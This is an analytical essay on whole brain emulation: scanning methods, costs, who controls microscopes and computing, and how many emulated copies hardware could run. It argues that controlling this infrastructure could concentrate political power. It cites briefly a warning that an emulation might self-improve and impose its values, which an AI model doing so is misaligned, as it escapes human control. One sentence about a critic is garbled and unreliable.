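# Control of brain scanning and computing infrastructure as a route to concentrated power

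## What brain emulation is and how owning it could become power

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into software, in enough detail that the software thinks and acts as that person would, through the same internal processes. Nobody has emulated a human brain. If someone did, the result would be a mind stored as a file. Whoever held the file could start and stop the mind, save its state, and run many copies at once, each with the skills and memories of the original person.

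An emulation needs a scanner to make it, and software and computers to run it. These things, together called the infrastructure, have owners. A company or government that controlled them could decide which minds exist, how many copies work and on what terms. The legal owner may not be the one in control. An engineer with the right passwords could start, stop, copy or alter the running minds without owning any of the infrastructure. Whoever can do this in practice is called the operator.

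### Emulation and simulation

The usual definition of brain emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford University. They borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by reproducing how the other machine works inside, while a simulation reproduces only the outward results.

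Sandberg and Bostrom also express the difference between simulation and emulation in symbols. Suppose a brain has a state x that changes by some rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and that its behavior is an output O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with its own rule F, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if F = f as well, up to a relabeling of the states. Taken strictly, this is probably too demanding, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so small initial errors grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model behaves as the original might well have.

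*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the more everyday example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But a diary holds far less information than its writer's brain, so when someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

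By this standard, some projects with similar-sounding aims are simulations. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Stanford scientists plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected over five years from roughly 100 people. This kind of imaging cannot pick out single neurons, so the "digital twin" will not contain anyone's wiring, however well it predicts brain activity. The difference matters to an operator because an emulation would carry over a real person's skills and loyalties, while a simulation might not.

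### Scan, functional model and computer

The scan is a record of one brain's wiring and chemistry. Current methods destroy the brain. Technicians chemically preserve the dead tissue, cut it into sections tens of nanometers thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section and people correct its mistakes, which is slow and expensive. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules at each synapse (the junction where one neuron acts on another), and Zanichelli and colleagues consider this a serious gap because those molecules help set the synapse's strength. Expansion microscopy, a newer method that swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve its synapses, keeps some of the molecular labels.

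Running a connectome also requires a functional model, the rules by which neurons and synapses respond and change. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists properties that a count of connections leaves out, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. Researchers have to get these values from living brains, and no one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. One researcher told MIT's McGovern Institute that there is no scientific consensus on how much detail is "good enough". Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, argues that any viable model must at least include the wiring, some non-neuronal cells, hormones and similar signals, accurate neural activity, and plasticity (the rewiring that comes with experience), but no existing model has all of these.

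The functional model does not require a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a full list of the brain's parts, plus the local rules for how they change, would be enough, even if nobody could explain how the parts produce thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as they understand the language it is written in. If that is right, a project could end up with working minds that its staff do not understand.

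The last requirement is a computer, which is limited more by memory and data movement than by raw speed. Schons estimates that emulating a mouse brain would take about 20 graphics processors and a human brain about 20,000, with every neuron modeled in the simplest possible form. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 such chips. It simulated about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of natural speed. The run is evidence about what computers can do, but hardly any about minds, because the group extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and cut the number of synapses per neuron to a fifth or a tenth of the real figure.

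### How far the science has come

Complete wiring maps exist only for very small animals. The table is based on Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the newest fly map, which Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026).

| Animal | Wiring map | Best recording of single neurons at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons |
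| Fruit fly | Complete for both sexes; the 2026 male map has 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimeter, about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain |
| Human | One cubic millimeter, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very small samples from patients |

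No complete mouse connectome exists, and the mapped human sample is less than a millionth of a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Schons, who co-wrote their report, expects a human brain on a computer within "the next few decades", while Januszewski and Jain write that modeling one remains out of reach.

In the boldest claim so far, Andregg (2026) announced in March, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, that Eon Systems, the startup he runs, had connected a fly's wiring to a simulated body. He called the result "a real uploaded animal". A follow-up, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains how it works. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The activity spreads through about 140,000 simplified neurons, each of which adds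 up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. The program then reads a few neurons that carry commands from brain to body and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". The body moves, its surroundings change, and the loop starts again 15 milliseconds later.

Eon Systems acknowledges the model's limits. It has no plasticity, so the fly cannot form long-term memories. Hunger and hormones are largely missing. The engineers set by hand how strongly a given brain signal should affect movement, and the activity in the visual system is "somewhat decorative". The walking comes from controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies. Zeleznikow-Johnston (2026), in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, concludes that the video would look much the same if a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) replaced the whole connectome. Andregg replies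 that uploading comes in levels. He also reports 91% "behavior accuracy", but neither he nor the technical write-up explains what Eon measured.

Zeleznikow-Johnston seems to me-too demonstrations what a good referee is to a paper, and later events have not overtaken the criticism.

The new male fly map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. Its release prompted a wave of online demonstrations in which fly brains seemed to play video games. Mineault looked into them in September 2026, found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

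The fly work does support the idea that wiring alone carries a good deal of information, since the brain model Eon started from could already predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. The missing plasticity matters most for any argument about power, because a mind that cannot form lasting memories cannot learn a job.

### From copyable minds to political power

In 1994, the economist Hanson asked what would happen if a contract lawyer became an emulation. She might agree to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to pay for its own hardware and still find life worth living. As long as wages stayed above that level, she could keep agreeing to more copies, until a large share of all contract lawyers were copies of her. Hanson's emulations mostly decide for themselves whether to be copied. But if a copy were stolen, whoever held the file would have that power, and Hanson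 warned that a single theft might lead to millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves".

Sandberg and Bostrom cited Hanson's work when they wrote that the economic impact of copyable brains "could be immense", though their workshop set social questions aside. Bostrom had already warned elsewhere that an emulation might improve its own intelligence and impose its values on the world, and that competition among emulations might become fierce enough to erode human values. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, discussed both dangers and added that copies of one tested and loyal mind could fill an army, a police force and a bureaucracy, each replaced by a fresh copy before its loyalty drifted. Shulman thought such a force could uphold a liberal constitution as easily as a permanent tyranny.

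Put together, these ideas yield an argument that control of the infrastructure leads to political power. It takes for granted that human emulation works, and then needs five claims:

1. A few people or organizations control the infrastructure.
2. They can run many copies.
3. The copies do skilled work, well enough to replace the people whose refusal would otherwise stop a seizure of power.
4. The copies stay obedient, even when the orders are illegitimate.
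5. Rivals and the state cannot respond in time.

The argument depends on all five claims being true. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33%. At 50% each, the total falls to about 3%. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. The claims can also hold to different degrees. A ruler who keeps some human supporters needs fewer copies, and a state has less time to react if the number of copies grows quickly. Harm is also possible even if some of the claims fail. For example, a firm with a million obedient workers and no political ambitions would still have great power over those workers.

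### Why some people want emulation anyway

Several writers who take these dangers seriously still think emulation could be a safer way to reach advanced AI than building it from scratch. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon notes that we know relatively well what to expect from people. An emulation would already have human values, whereas designers would have to put them into an artificial mind. Emulation might also give researchers more time. If a project were four years ahead of its rivals and its emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand years of working time to spend on safety. Salamon also mentions that "Big Brother" could reload saved minds to keep their goals fixed.

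Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about screening human minds for antisocial tendencies, and that the brain's tangled structure would slow any attempt at rapid self-improvement. Eth also points out that the world already has seven billion minds of human intelligence and none has taken over. This last point is somewhat reassuring about a single rogue emulation, but much less so about an operator with a million obedient copies.

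*Alignment as uploading with more steps* has the same gap. It argues that an emulation that became the world's sole power would carefully guard the person it came from. That may be true, but everyone else would depend on that person's character.

Eth reports Bostrom's objection that developing emulations first would put humanity through two dangerous transitions instead of one, because AI built from scratch would eventually outperform the emulations. Eth replies that fast, carefully chosen emulated researchers would handle the second transition better than people could, but concedes that market competition might select for profitable minds over ethical ones.

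Another objection is to the research itself. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a finished emulation would be very helpful, but argues that a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problems would mostly speed up AI. Salamon had left that question open, since better brain imaging, neuroscience and hardware also help people build brain-like AI. Schons took up emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but is now less certain that it would, because AI has advanced so fast.

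## Scanning capacity and the choice of which minds are emulated

Every emulation starts with a brain scan, so a group that controlled all the scanners could decide who is emulated. How long it could keep that control depends on how hard scanning is for everyone else. Scanning is still so hard that nobody has scanned even a whole mouse brain, which is about 1/2,400 the volume of a human brain, in enough detail to emulate it.

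### From a brain to a wiring diagram

The scanning process begins at death. Technicians put an animal down while flushing its brain with chemicals that fix the tissue in place, then remove the brain. A person who wanted their brain preserved equally well would probably have to die at a planned time or have a team waiting at the bedside.

The next steps depend on the microscope. For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out, and then cut it into sections. For expansion microscopy, they soak thicker slices in a gel much like the absorbent in diapers. Balwit explains in *Barcoding Brains* that the gel's negatively charged chains repel each other, so the tissue swells evenly and keeps its shape. Routine recipes enlarge it 4 to 16 times in each direction. A human brain enlarged 16 times in each direction would fill about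 five cubic meters. Antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes then stick to particular proteins and make them visible.

Neurons are hard to trace because a one-millimeter axon (a neuron's outgoing fiber) can run through 50,000 images, and one mistake can split the traced axon in two or join it to another cell. In the cubic millimeter of human tissue mentioned earlier, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. E11 Bio (2025), a nonprofit that develops scanning methods, notes that tracing about 1,500 mouse neurons took years of revision and more than a million manual fixes.

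Proofreading the 86 billion neurons of a human brain at 3.5 hours each would take 300 billion hours. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a Google system, PATHFINDER, that increased proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images. Even at that speed, the job would occupy about two million people full-time for a year. A human scan therefore requires software whose output needs almost no checking. Schons finds that many experts expect such software soon, and given the pace of AI progress, proofreading seems the step least likely to remain a chokepoint.

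E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier. In its method, PRISM, harmless viruses carry genes into a living brain, where each neuron makes its own random mix of protein tags. The mix works as a barcode, so software can recognize a neuron again after losing track of it. Eighteen tags give 262,144 possible barcodes, far too few for the mouse's 70 million neurons, but each extra tag doubles the number. Using PRISM on a person would be much harder. The neurons have to make the tags while they are alive, so the method can't be used on a brain that is already preserved, and the best virus delivered through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

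### Electron microscopy against expansion microscopy

Researchers have used electron microscopy for every complete connectome so far. The fastest machines split their beam into 91 smaller ones that work in parallel. Allowing for downtime, such a machine records 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. Electron microscopy misses most molecules and has trouble detecting gap junctions, the tiny channels through which some neurons pass current directly.

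Expansion microscopy can show both. In a 2025 test called LICONN, researchers expanded mouse tissue, labeled several synaptic proteins and gap junctions, and traced the neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscopy projects. With an ordinary laboratory light microscope, imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimeter took 6.5 hours, at about 17 million voxels per second. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the slow speed to the microscope rather than the chemistry, and expect faster optics to close the gap.

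Whether brain scanning concentrates power may depend more on the price of the machines than on their speed. A few institutions could control scanning if a human scan needs thousands of rare electron microscopes, but if thousands of fairly simple light microscopes are enough, any large company or medium-sized country could probably build its own plant.

### What one human brain would take

A scope-year is the work one microscope does in a year. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, which is 80 scope-years. Scaling up by volume gives about 190,000 scope-years for a human brain. The mouse figure is an optimistic projection because it assumes that every machine runs day and night at 200 million voxels per second. At 100 million, the lower end of the report's range, the human figure doubles.

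At LICONN's pace of about 1.3 cubic millimeters per microscope-year, imaging a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin plane of tissue at a time, already record voxels about 56 times faster. If they could image LICONN's samples in the same detail, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years, but the fast instruments do not yet have enough resolution for a dense wiring map.

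| | Electron microscopy | Expansion, as tested | Expansion with faster optics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope-years per human brain | About 190,000 | About 900,000 | About 16,000 |
| Price of one microscope | $0.5 million to $10 million | A few hundred thousand dollars | $175,000 to $250,000 |
| Microscopes for a one-year scan | $95 billion to $1.9 trillion | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $2.8 billion to $4 billion |
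| Basis | Cubic-millimeter maps of mouse and human tissue | A mouse sample of 0.001 cubic millimeters | A projection |

LICONN's voxels are about 2.4 times larger than those in the electron microscopy estimate, so the first and last columns are not fully comparable, and part of the twelvefold advantage comes from coarser imaging.

A project could buy fewer electron microscopes and run them for longer. Over four years, it would need about 48,000, which would cost at least $24 billion, plus roughly the same amount for maintenance. That estimate assumes the cheapest instruments, and the 91-beam machines cost millions each. Zanichelli and colleagues give an hourly cost of $1,000 to $5,000 for this kind of microscope. At the lower rate, 190,000 scope-years would cost about $1.7 trillion.

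By comparison, the fast expansion scan resembles a large factory. If technicians cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimeter, and each block takes an hour and a half of handling, or two and a half hours with extra rounds of staining, a one-year scan needs about 1,000 to 1,700 full-time staff. Each of the 16,000 microscopes has to scan 75 blocks, taking about five days for each. A project that built its own microscopes might spend $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion on parts and employ another 500 to 2,000 people to assemble them.

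These figures are probably too low, because they leave out consumables, microscope downtime and failed samples. The expansion recipes that Zanichelli and colleagues describe start from slices 50 to 70 micrometers thick, so the team might have to handle each block as 14 to 20 separate slices. Labeling around 20 proteins could take four rounds of imaging, which would raise the total to 64,000 microscope-years, though software that predicts protein locations from the shape of the tissue might eliminate some of those rounds. Scanning also destroys the brain, so the team could not go back for an important molecule it had missed. A careful project would therefore practice first on many mice and perhaps on monkeys.

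Storage is a further expense. Scanning a human brain at 10-nanometer resolution produces 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of raw images, compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Existing compression shrinks the images 128-fold, to around 20 exabytes. The compressed data would still arrive at about 5 terabits per second for a year, which large data centers can handle if they are next to the microscopes. The owner of a scanning plant would therefore also need a data center, or a close partner who has one.

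### Forecasts and sales pitches

Most cost estimates are for a mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, projected that twenty electron microscopes could image one in about five years. According to Schons, the trust put imaging at $200 million to $300 million and proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion, with the whole project taking up to 17 years. The imaging would take about 100 microscope-years, close to the 80 estimated by Zanichelli and colleagues.

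E11 Bio wants to map a mouse brain for $100 million. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) sets the end of 2029 as the target. Payne, who founded the organization, expects expansion microscopy to cut imaging costs to a tenth, better software to make tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper, and barcodes to remove most of the proofreading. Mapping each further mouse brain might then cost tens of millions of dollars, or even $10 million. The plan depends on increasing both the number of barcodes and the volume of tissue about tenfold every year. Schons also thinks it possible to map a mouse brain for $100 million in about five years.

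For a human brain, Schons multiplies the mouse estimate by about 1,000 and gets roughly $100 billion for the first scan and tens of billions for each later one, at today's equipment prices. The $100 billion figure is some 25 times the cost of the microscopes in the fast expansion scenario, but it seems the safer guide for now because that scenario uses microscopes that do not yet work well enough. Schons's more hopeful forecast is a complete human emulation for tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s, with an error of perhaps tenfold in cost and 20 to 50 years in the date.

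An early version of the website of Eon Systems, the startup behind the virtual fly, offered human uploads for $7 million each in "Year 2", with four months of work per person. The price would then fall to $600,000 in year 4 and $100,000 in year 6, a decline Eon compared to the falling price of genome sequencing. These prices are the company's hopes. Eon says it scans one cubic millimeter a month, and at that rate a human brain would take 100,000 years. To finish one in four months, it would have to work 300,000 times faster.

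Eon's plan to emulate a mouse has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon intends to do this within two years. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimeters, so the scanning alone would take more than 40 years at Eon's stated pace. Eon says that the pace is increasing, and a better-funded company could buy more microscopes. But when Untapped Ventures announced its investment in Eon's seed round, the round totaled $3.5 million, half the advertised price of one early upload.

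### Who can scan today

No one can yet scan a human brain for emulation, so no one has a monopoly. Existing scanning capacity is spread across a few laboratories that often work together. Zanichelli and colleagues write that only a handful of facilities have several fast electron microscopes. Harvard, Google Research and Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, have spent years recording and then mapping the brain of a single zebrafish larva. Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025) reports that an international team took nine years to map one cubic millimeter of mouse brain.

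Much of the money is public. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes a US government program, BRAIN CONNECTS, that aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a less detailed one of the human brain. According to Schons, the program aims to map about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033. SYNAPSE, a consortium in Asia and the Pacific, coordinates about ten synchrotrons (large machines that produce intense X-rays) to image an entire human brain. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimeter per minute, at which a human brain would take a little over two years. Its images are too coarse to show synapses, but one proposal would overcome this by combining the X-rays with expanded tissue.

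Public funders are also paying for alternatives. UIC Today's *Super-fast microscopes may help researchers map entire mouse brain* covers a $4.8 million grant to adapt photoemission microscopy, a technique from the 1960s that uses an ultraviolet laser to knock electrons out of the sample. The team hopes to image a mouse brain in three years with a fairly affordable machine. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes Davi Bock's plan to run electron microscopy projects for researchers who have no access to the equipment. Bock's lab took the images for the first complete fly brain map.

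Among companies, Eon Systems claims to have imaged the most brain tissue. On an early version of its website, Eon reports imaging 1.35 cubic millimeters of mouse brain, or 35% of all neural tissue ever scanned. A later version raises this to 1.81 cubic millimeters and 47%. Both percentages imply the same world total, about 3.85 cubic millimeters. But Eon's own scans had grown by 0.46 cubic millimeters, so the total should have grown by at least as much, and the later share should be 42% at most. The 3.85 total is plausible for the earlier claim. The two large public samples, one from a mouse and one from a human, account for about two cubic millimeters, and Eon's first 1.35 leaves roughly half a cubic millimeter for everyone else. Eon's figures count imaged tissue, however, and turning images into a proofread map takes further work.

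Even a large share of the scanned tissue gives nobody much control, because so little has been scanned. Eon's 1.81 cubic millimeters are less than 0.4% of a mouse brain and about 1.5 millionths of a human one. If BRAIN CONNECTS meets its 2028 target, that program alone will scan more than four times Eon's implied world total.

Suppliers might have more leverage than any of these groups. Zeiss, the German optics company, built 61-beam electron microscopes as early as 2015, and few firms could make such a machine. If electron microscopy turned out to be the only way to scan a human brain, a supplier could choose its customers, and a government could block exports. Expansion microscopy weakens this control because it uses light microscopes, which many more firms can build, and because E11 Bio plans to publish its methods.

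Cheap microscopes make it easier to enter the field, but the scale of the work favors concentration. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that even a mouse connectome may need one central facility, which could reduce the number of groups able to take part. For humans, they imagine plants as large as modern chip factories. Scanning a person within a year still takes thousands of microscopes and staff who know how to handle the tissue, though a plant of that size would be hard to hide.

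### New minds and new copies

Scanning limits how many different people can become emulations, but not how many copies of each can exist. The fast expansion plant, with its 16,000 microscopes, scans one person a year, so a team of 100 different experts would take it a century. Running 100 copies of the first expert would require no more scanning, only enough computers. Schons estimates that a simple human emulation needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, and a link carrying 100 gigabits per second could send 3 petabytes to another data center in under three days.

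The scanning cost per emulation also falls as the owner runs more copies. If scanning one person costs $4 billion, the scan adds $4 billion to the cost of a single emulation, but only $4 million each if the owner runs 1,000. An owner who wants a large workforce therefore has good reason to scan a few people very carefully and copy them many times. The early emulated population could be huge and still consist of copies of a handful of people, chosen by whoever decided who was scanned first.

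That decision would matter most at the start. While only one plant is working, its owner chooses every person who is emulated. Rivals must build a plant, practice on animals and complete a scan before they have their first emulation. The lead could last a year or several. AI may shorten the software work, but Schons doubts that it will shorten the physical steps, where chemistry and tissue handling limit the speed.

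Present scanning methods kill the person, which would limit the owner's choice of whom to emulate. A project would need volunteers who are dying or who trust the technology enough to accept death, and Eon's price list lists "terminal patients and early adopters" as its first customers. The most skilled or most loyal candidates may refuse. Brain preservation could widen the choice somewhat, since an owner with a store of preserved brains could decide years later which to scan.

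If only a few people understand a weapons system or a new field of science, an owner who scans one of them gains an advantage that rivals may struggle to match. Because the scan destroys the brain, nobody else can scan that person. Cheaper scanners will not end this kind of monopoly, though a stolen or shared file would. The monopoly gives less power when other people have similar skills. For example, a rival who cannot scan a particular programmer can scan one of thousands of other good ones.

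Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, without any particular person's memories and character, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. Someone could then own the world's only human emulation and still be unable to emulate a chosen general or scientist. A generic mind might be useful as a worker once trained, but it would not have a known person's loyalty.

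Whether scanning stays important after the first few minds depends partly on whether emulations can learn. Without learning, their knowledge stops at the date of the scan, and their owner must keep scanning people to keep up. If they can learn, the owner of a few good scans can train copies for new jobs and hardly needs the scanner again. A monopoly on scanning then loses most of its value once rivals have scanned, bought or stolen a few capable minds, after which the size of each side's workforce depends on its computers.

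## Computing power and the number of copies that can run

An owner with a working emulation can run only as many copies as the available computers allow. The maximum number is

N = C / (c × s)

where C is the computing stock, c is the number of chips that one copy needs to run at human speed, and s is the copy's speed relative to a human. Both C and c are in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

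Suppose the world has 40 million H100-equivalents and one copy needs 20,000 of them to run at human speed. If every AI chip on Earth were used only for this, 2,000 copies could run. With 1% of the chips, 20 could run. Running a million copies would require either 500 times fewer chips per copy, which is 40, or 500 times more chips in total.

A fair estimate of the world total at the end of 2026 is 40 million. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, puts the total at 20.2 million on March 31, 2026, in *Largest AI Data Center*. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would bring it to 49 million by the end of December. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year.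 If additions keep growing at that rate, the total would reach 40 million.

### How many chips one copy needs

The number of chips per copy is much less certain. The estimate starts from a calculation by Zanichelli and colleagues that a moderately detailed model of a human brain, running at human speed, needs 1.4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations per second. The model has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Each neuron is split into five compartments with their own electrical equations, and the synapses strengthen or weaken briefly after use. The computer updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second, and the synapses account for 98% of the arithmetic.

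An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations of this kind per second. Its advertised speed is much higher, but that applies to multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and the brain's wiring is sparse and irregular. One copy would need about 209,000 chips for the arithmetic alone, but those chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, reading all of them 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes per second, and an H100 can move only about 3 terabytes per second to and from its memory. One copy would then need nine million chips, and the world could run four copies.

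A better program could avoid most of this work. Neurons fire only about one to five times a second on average, and between spikes a synapse's state decays along a known curve. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating all the decay since the last update in one step. If neurons fire once a second, this cuts the synapses' arithmetic about 800-fold. The saving for the whole brain is smaller, perhaps 10- to 50-fold, because the neurons still need constant updating and the chips must send each other spikes. That range is uncertain because published tests of the method cover networks on a single chip.

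Storing numbers less precisely roughly doubles the speed of the arithmetic. The original estimate leaves out long-term plasticity, which a mind needs to learn a job. Including it requires about twice the arithmetic and twice the memory per synapse. With all these changes, the model needs about 6 × 10^17 operations per second, which about 5,000 chips can supply.

The program still has to keep every synapse's state in fast memory, even states it rarely reads. Together they take up about 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one copy needs about 40,000 chips just to store them.

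Getting down to 20,000 chips requires pruning, or deleting the weakest synapses in the hope that they contribute little. Moderate pruning might shrink the memory to 2 petabytes, and aggressive pruning to 1 petabyte, or roughly 10,000 chips. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves properly after pruning, so 40,000 chips is the safer figure for now, and the estimate of 2,000 copies worldwide may be double the real number. Schons's estimate of about 20,000 chips was for much simpler neurons, but simplifying the neurons saves little if the computer must still hold trillions of synapses.

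The copy counts here are also rough because H100-equivalents measure speed but not memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that AI models use. A chip with twice the H100's speed and the same memory counts as two H100-equivalents, but it can hold no more of a brain than one H100. The copy counts would therefore be too high wherever memory has grown more slowly than speed.

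### What the largest data center could run

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, name Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at about 1,112,000 H100-equivalents as of August. If each copy needs 20,000 H100-equivalents, the site could run 55 copies. The higher estimate of chips per copy lowers this to 27, and the lower estimate raises it to 111. Epoch AI projects 1,824,000 H100-equivalents for early 2027, enough for 91 copies at 20,000 each, which is still fewer than the 100 copies of one expert imagined in the previous section.

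The computers at Colossus 2 draw 946 megawatts, or about 17 megawatts per copy. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the city of San Diego's average power demand at about 800 megawatts, enough to run 47 copies. A million copies on the same hardware would need 17 terawatts, about five times the electricity the world now generates.

Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion, or about $640 million per copy. A $4 billion scan spread over 1,000 copies would cost $4 million per copy, which is 160 times less. At these prices, computers limit the size of an emulated workforce far more than scanning does.

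Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for another two years, the largest site could run about 600 copies, still far fewer than the number of people a government or a large company employs.

### How fast a copy could think

A project might prefer a few fast minds to many slow ones. Both the formula and *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) assume that a faster emulation needs proportionally more computing. This overestimates the extra chips needed when memory determines the number of chips. At human speed, the arithmetic would use only about a quarter of the 20,000 chips' capacity, so the same chips could run the copy several times faster. Within that range, raising the speed s does not reduce the number of copies N.

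The model can run at up to about five times human speed. It advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and every chip has to finish one step and exchange spikes with the others before the next can begin. At human speed, each step can take 100 microseconds. Each of the 20,000 chips handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to solve their equations. At five times human speed, a step has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for synapses and communication. At ten times human speed, a step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, which is less than the neuron equations alone require.

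An owner could spread each brain over more chips, but would then have to run fewer copies. That shortens the calculations but does little to shorten the time messages take to travel. At 100 times human speed, a whole step would have to fit into one microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to cross the network and return.

Salamon's thousandfold speed-up is therefore far beyond what this hardware could do. At five times human speed, a four-year lead would give each emulated researcher 20 years of working time. That could help a group that had to plan or write software quickly. It would help less with work that depends on experiments or other people, since those would not speed up.

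### What distillation or better chips might change

The largest savings might come from distillation, training a smaller neural network to reproduce what a larger system does. In 2020, the researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. That is about 1/600 of the arithmetic the detailed model needs. If the number of chips fell in proportion, each copy would need 33 chips, and the world's present stock could run 1.2 million copies.

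But a network could do a person's work without being that person. Carlsmith's figure concerns task performance, and a distilled copy might count only as a simulation under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition. The reduction in computing power would also depend on how the network was trained. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could train a small network to imitate the recorded activity of each one, and they would have a great deal of data to use. They would have far less if they could use only the emulation's outward behavior.

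Someone's behavior over the next few seconds is probably much easier to distill than the way their beliefs change over months. To collect examples of slow change, the project would have to run the full emulation for a long time. At five times human speed, one year of experience would take more than ten weeks and occupy 20,000 chips throughout. Because loyalty can fade slowly, an operator who wanted loyal workers would have the most trouble checking the trait they cared about.

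Better chips could allow more copies to run without any change to the emulated mind. The arithmetic for a copy needs only about 5,000 H100s, so a machine with more memory per processor might run one on a quarter of the processors now estimated. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This suggests that counting operations can understate hardware progress, although a chip that runs language models well may be less suited to the brain's irregular traffic. If capacity for emulations also grew 4.6-fold a year, it would increase 500-fold in about four years, compared with almost seven years at 2.5-fold a year. At either rate, chips would have to become far more energy-efficient for the electricity supply to support that increase.

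### Who owns the computers

The most recent figures for individual companies are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. The five largest US owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American firms, though this excludes smuggled chips and computers rented abroad.

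The table converts these holdings into copies at human speed, if the owner used every chip for emulations.

| Owner or site | H100-equivalents | Copies at 40,000 chips each | Copies at 20,000 | Copies at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2026 (projected) | 40 million | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Five largest US owners, end of 2025 | About 14 million | 350 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Google, end of 2025 | About 5 million | 125 | 250 | 500 |
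| All Chinese companies, end of 2025 | About 1 million | 25 | 50 | 100 |
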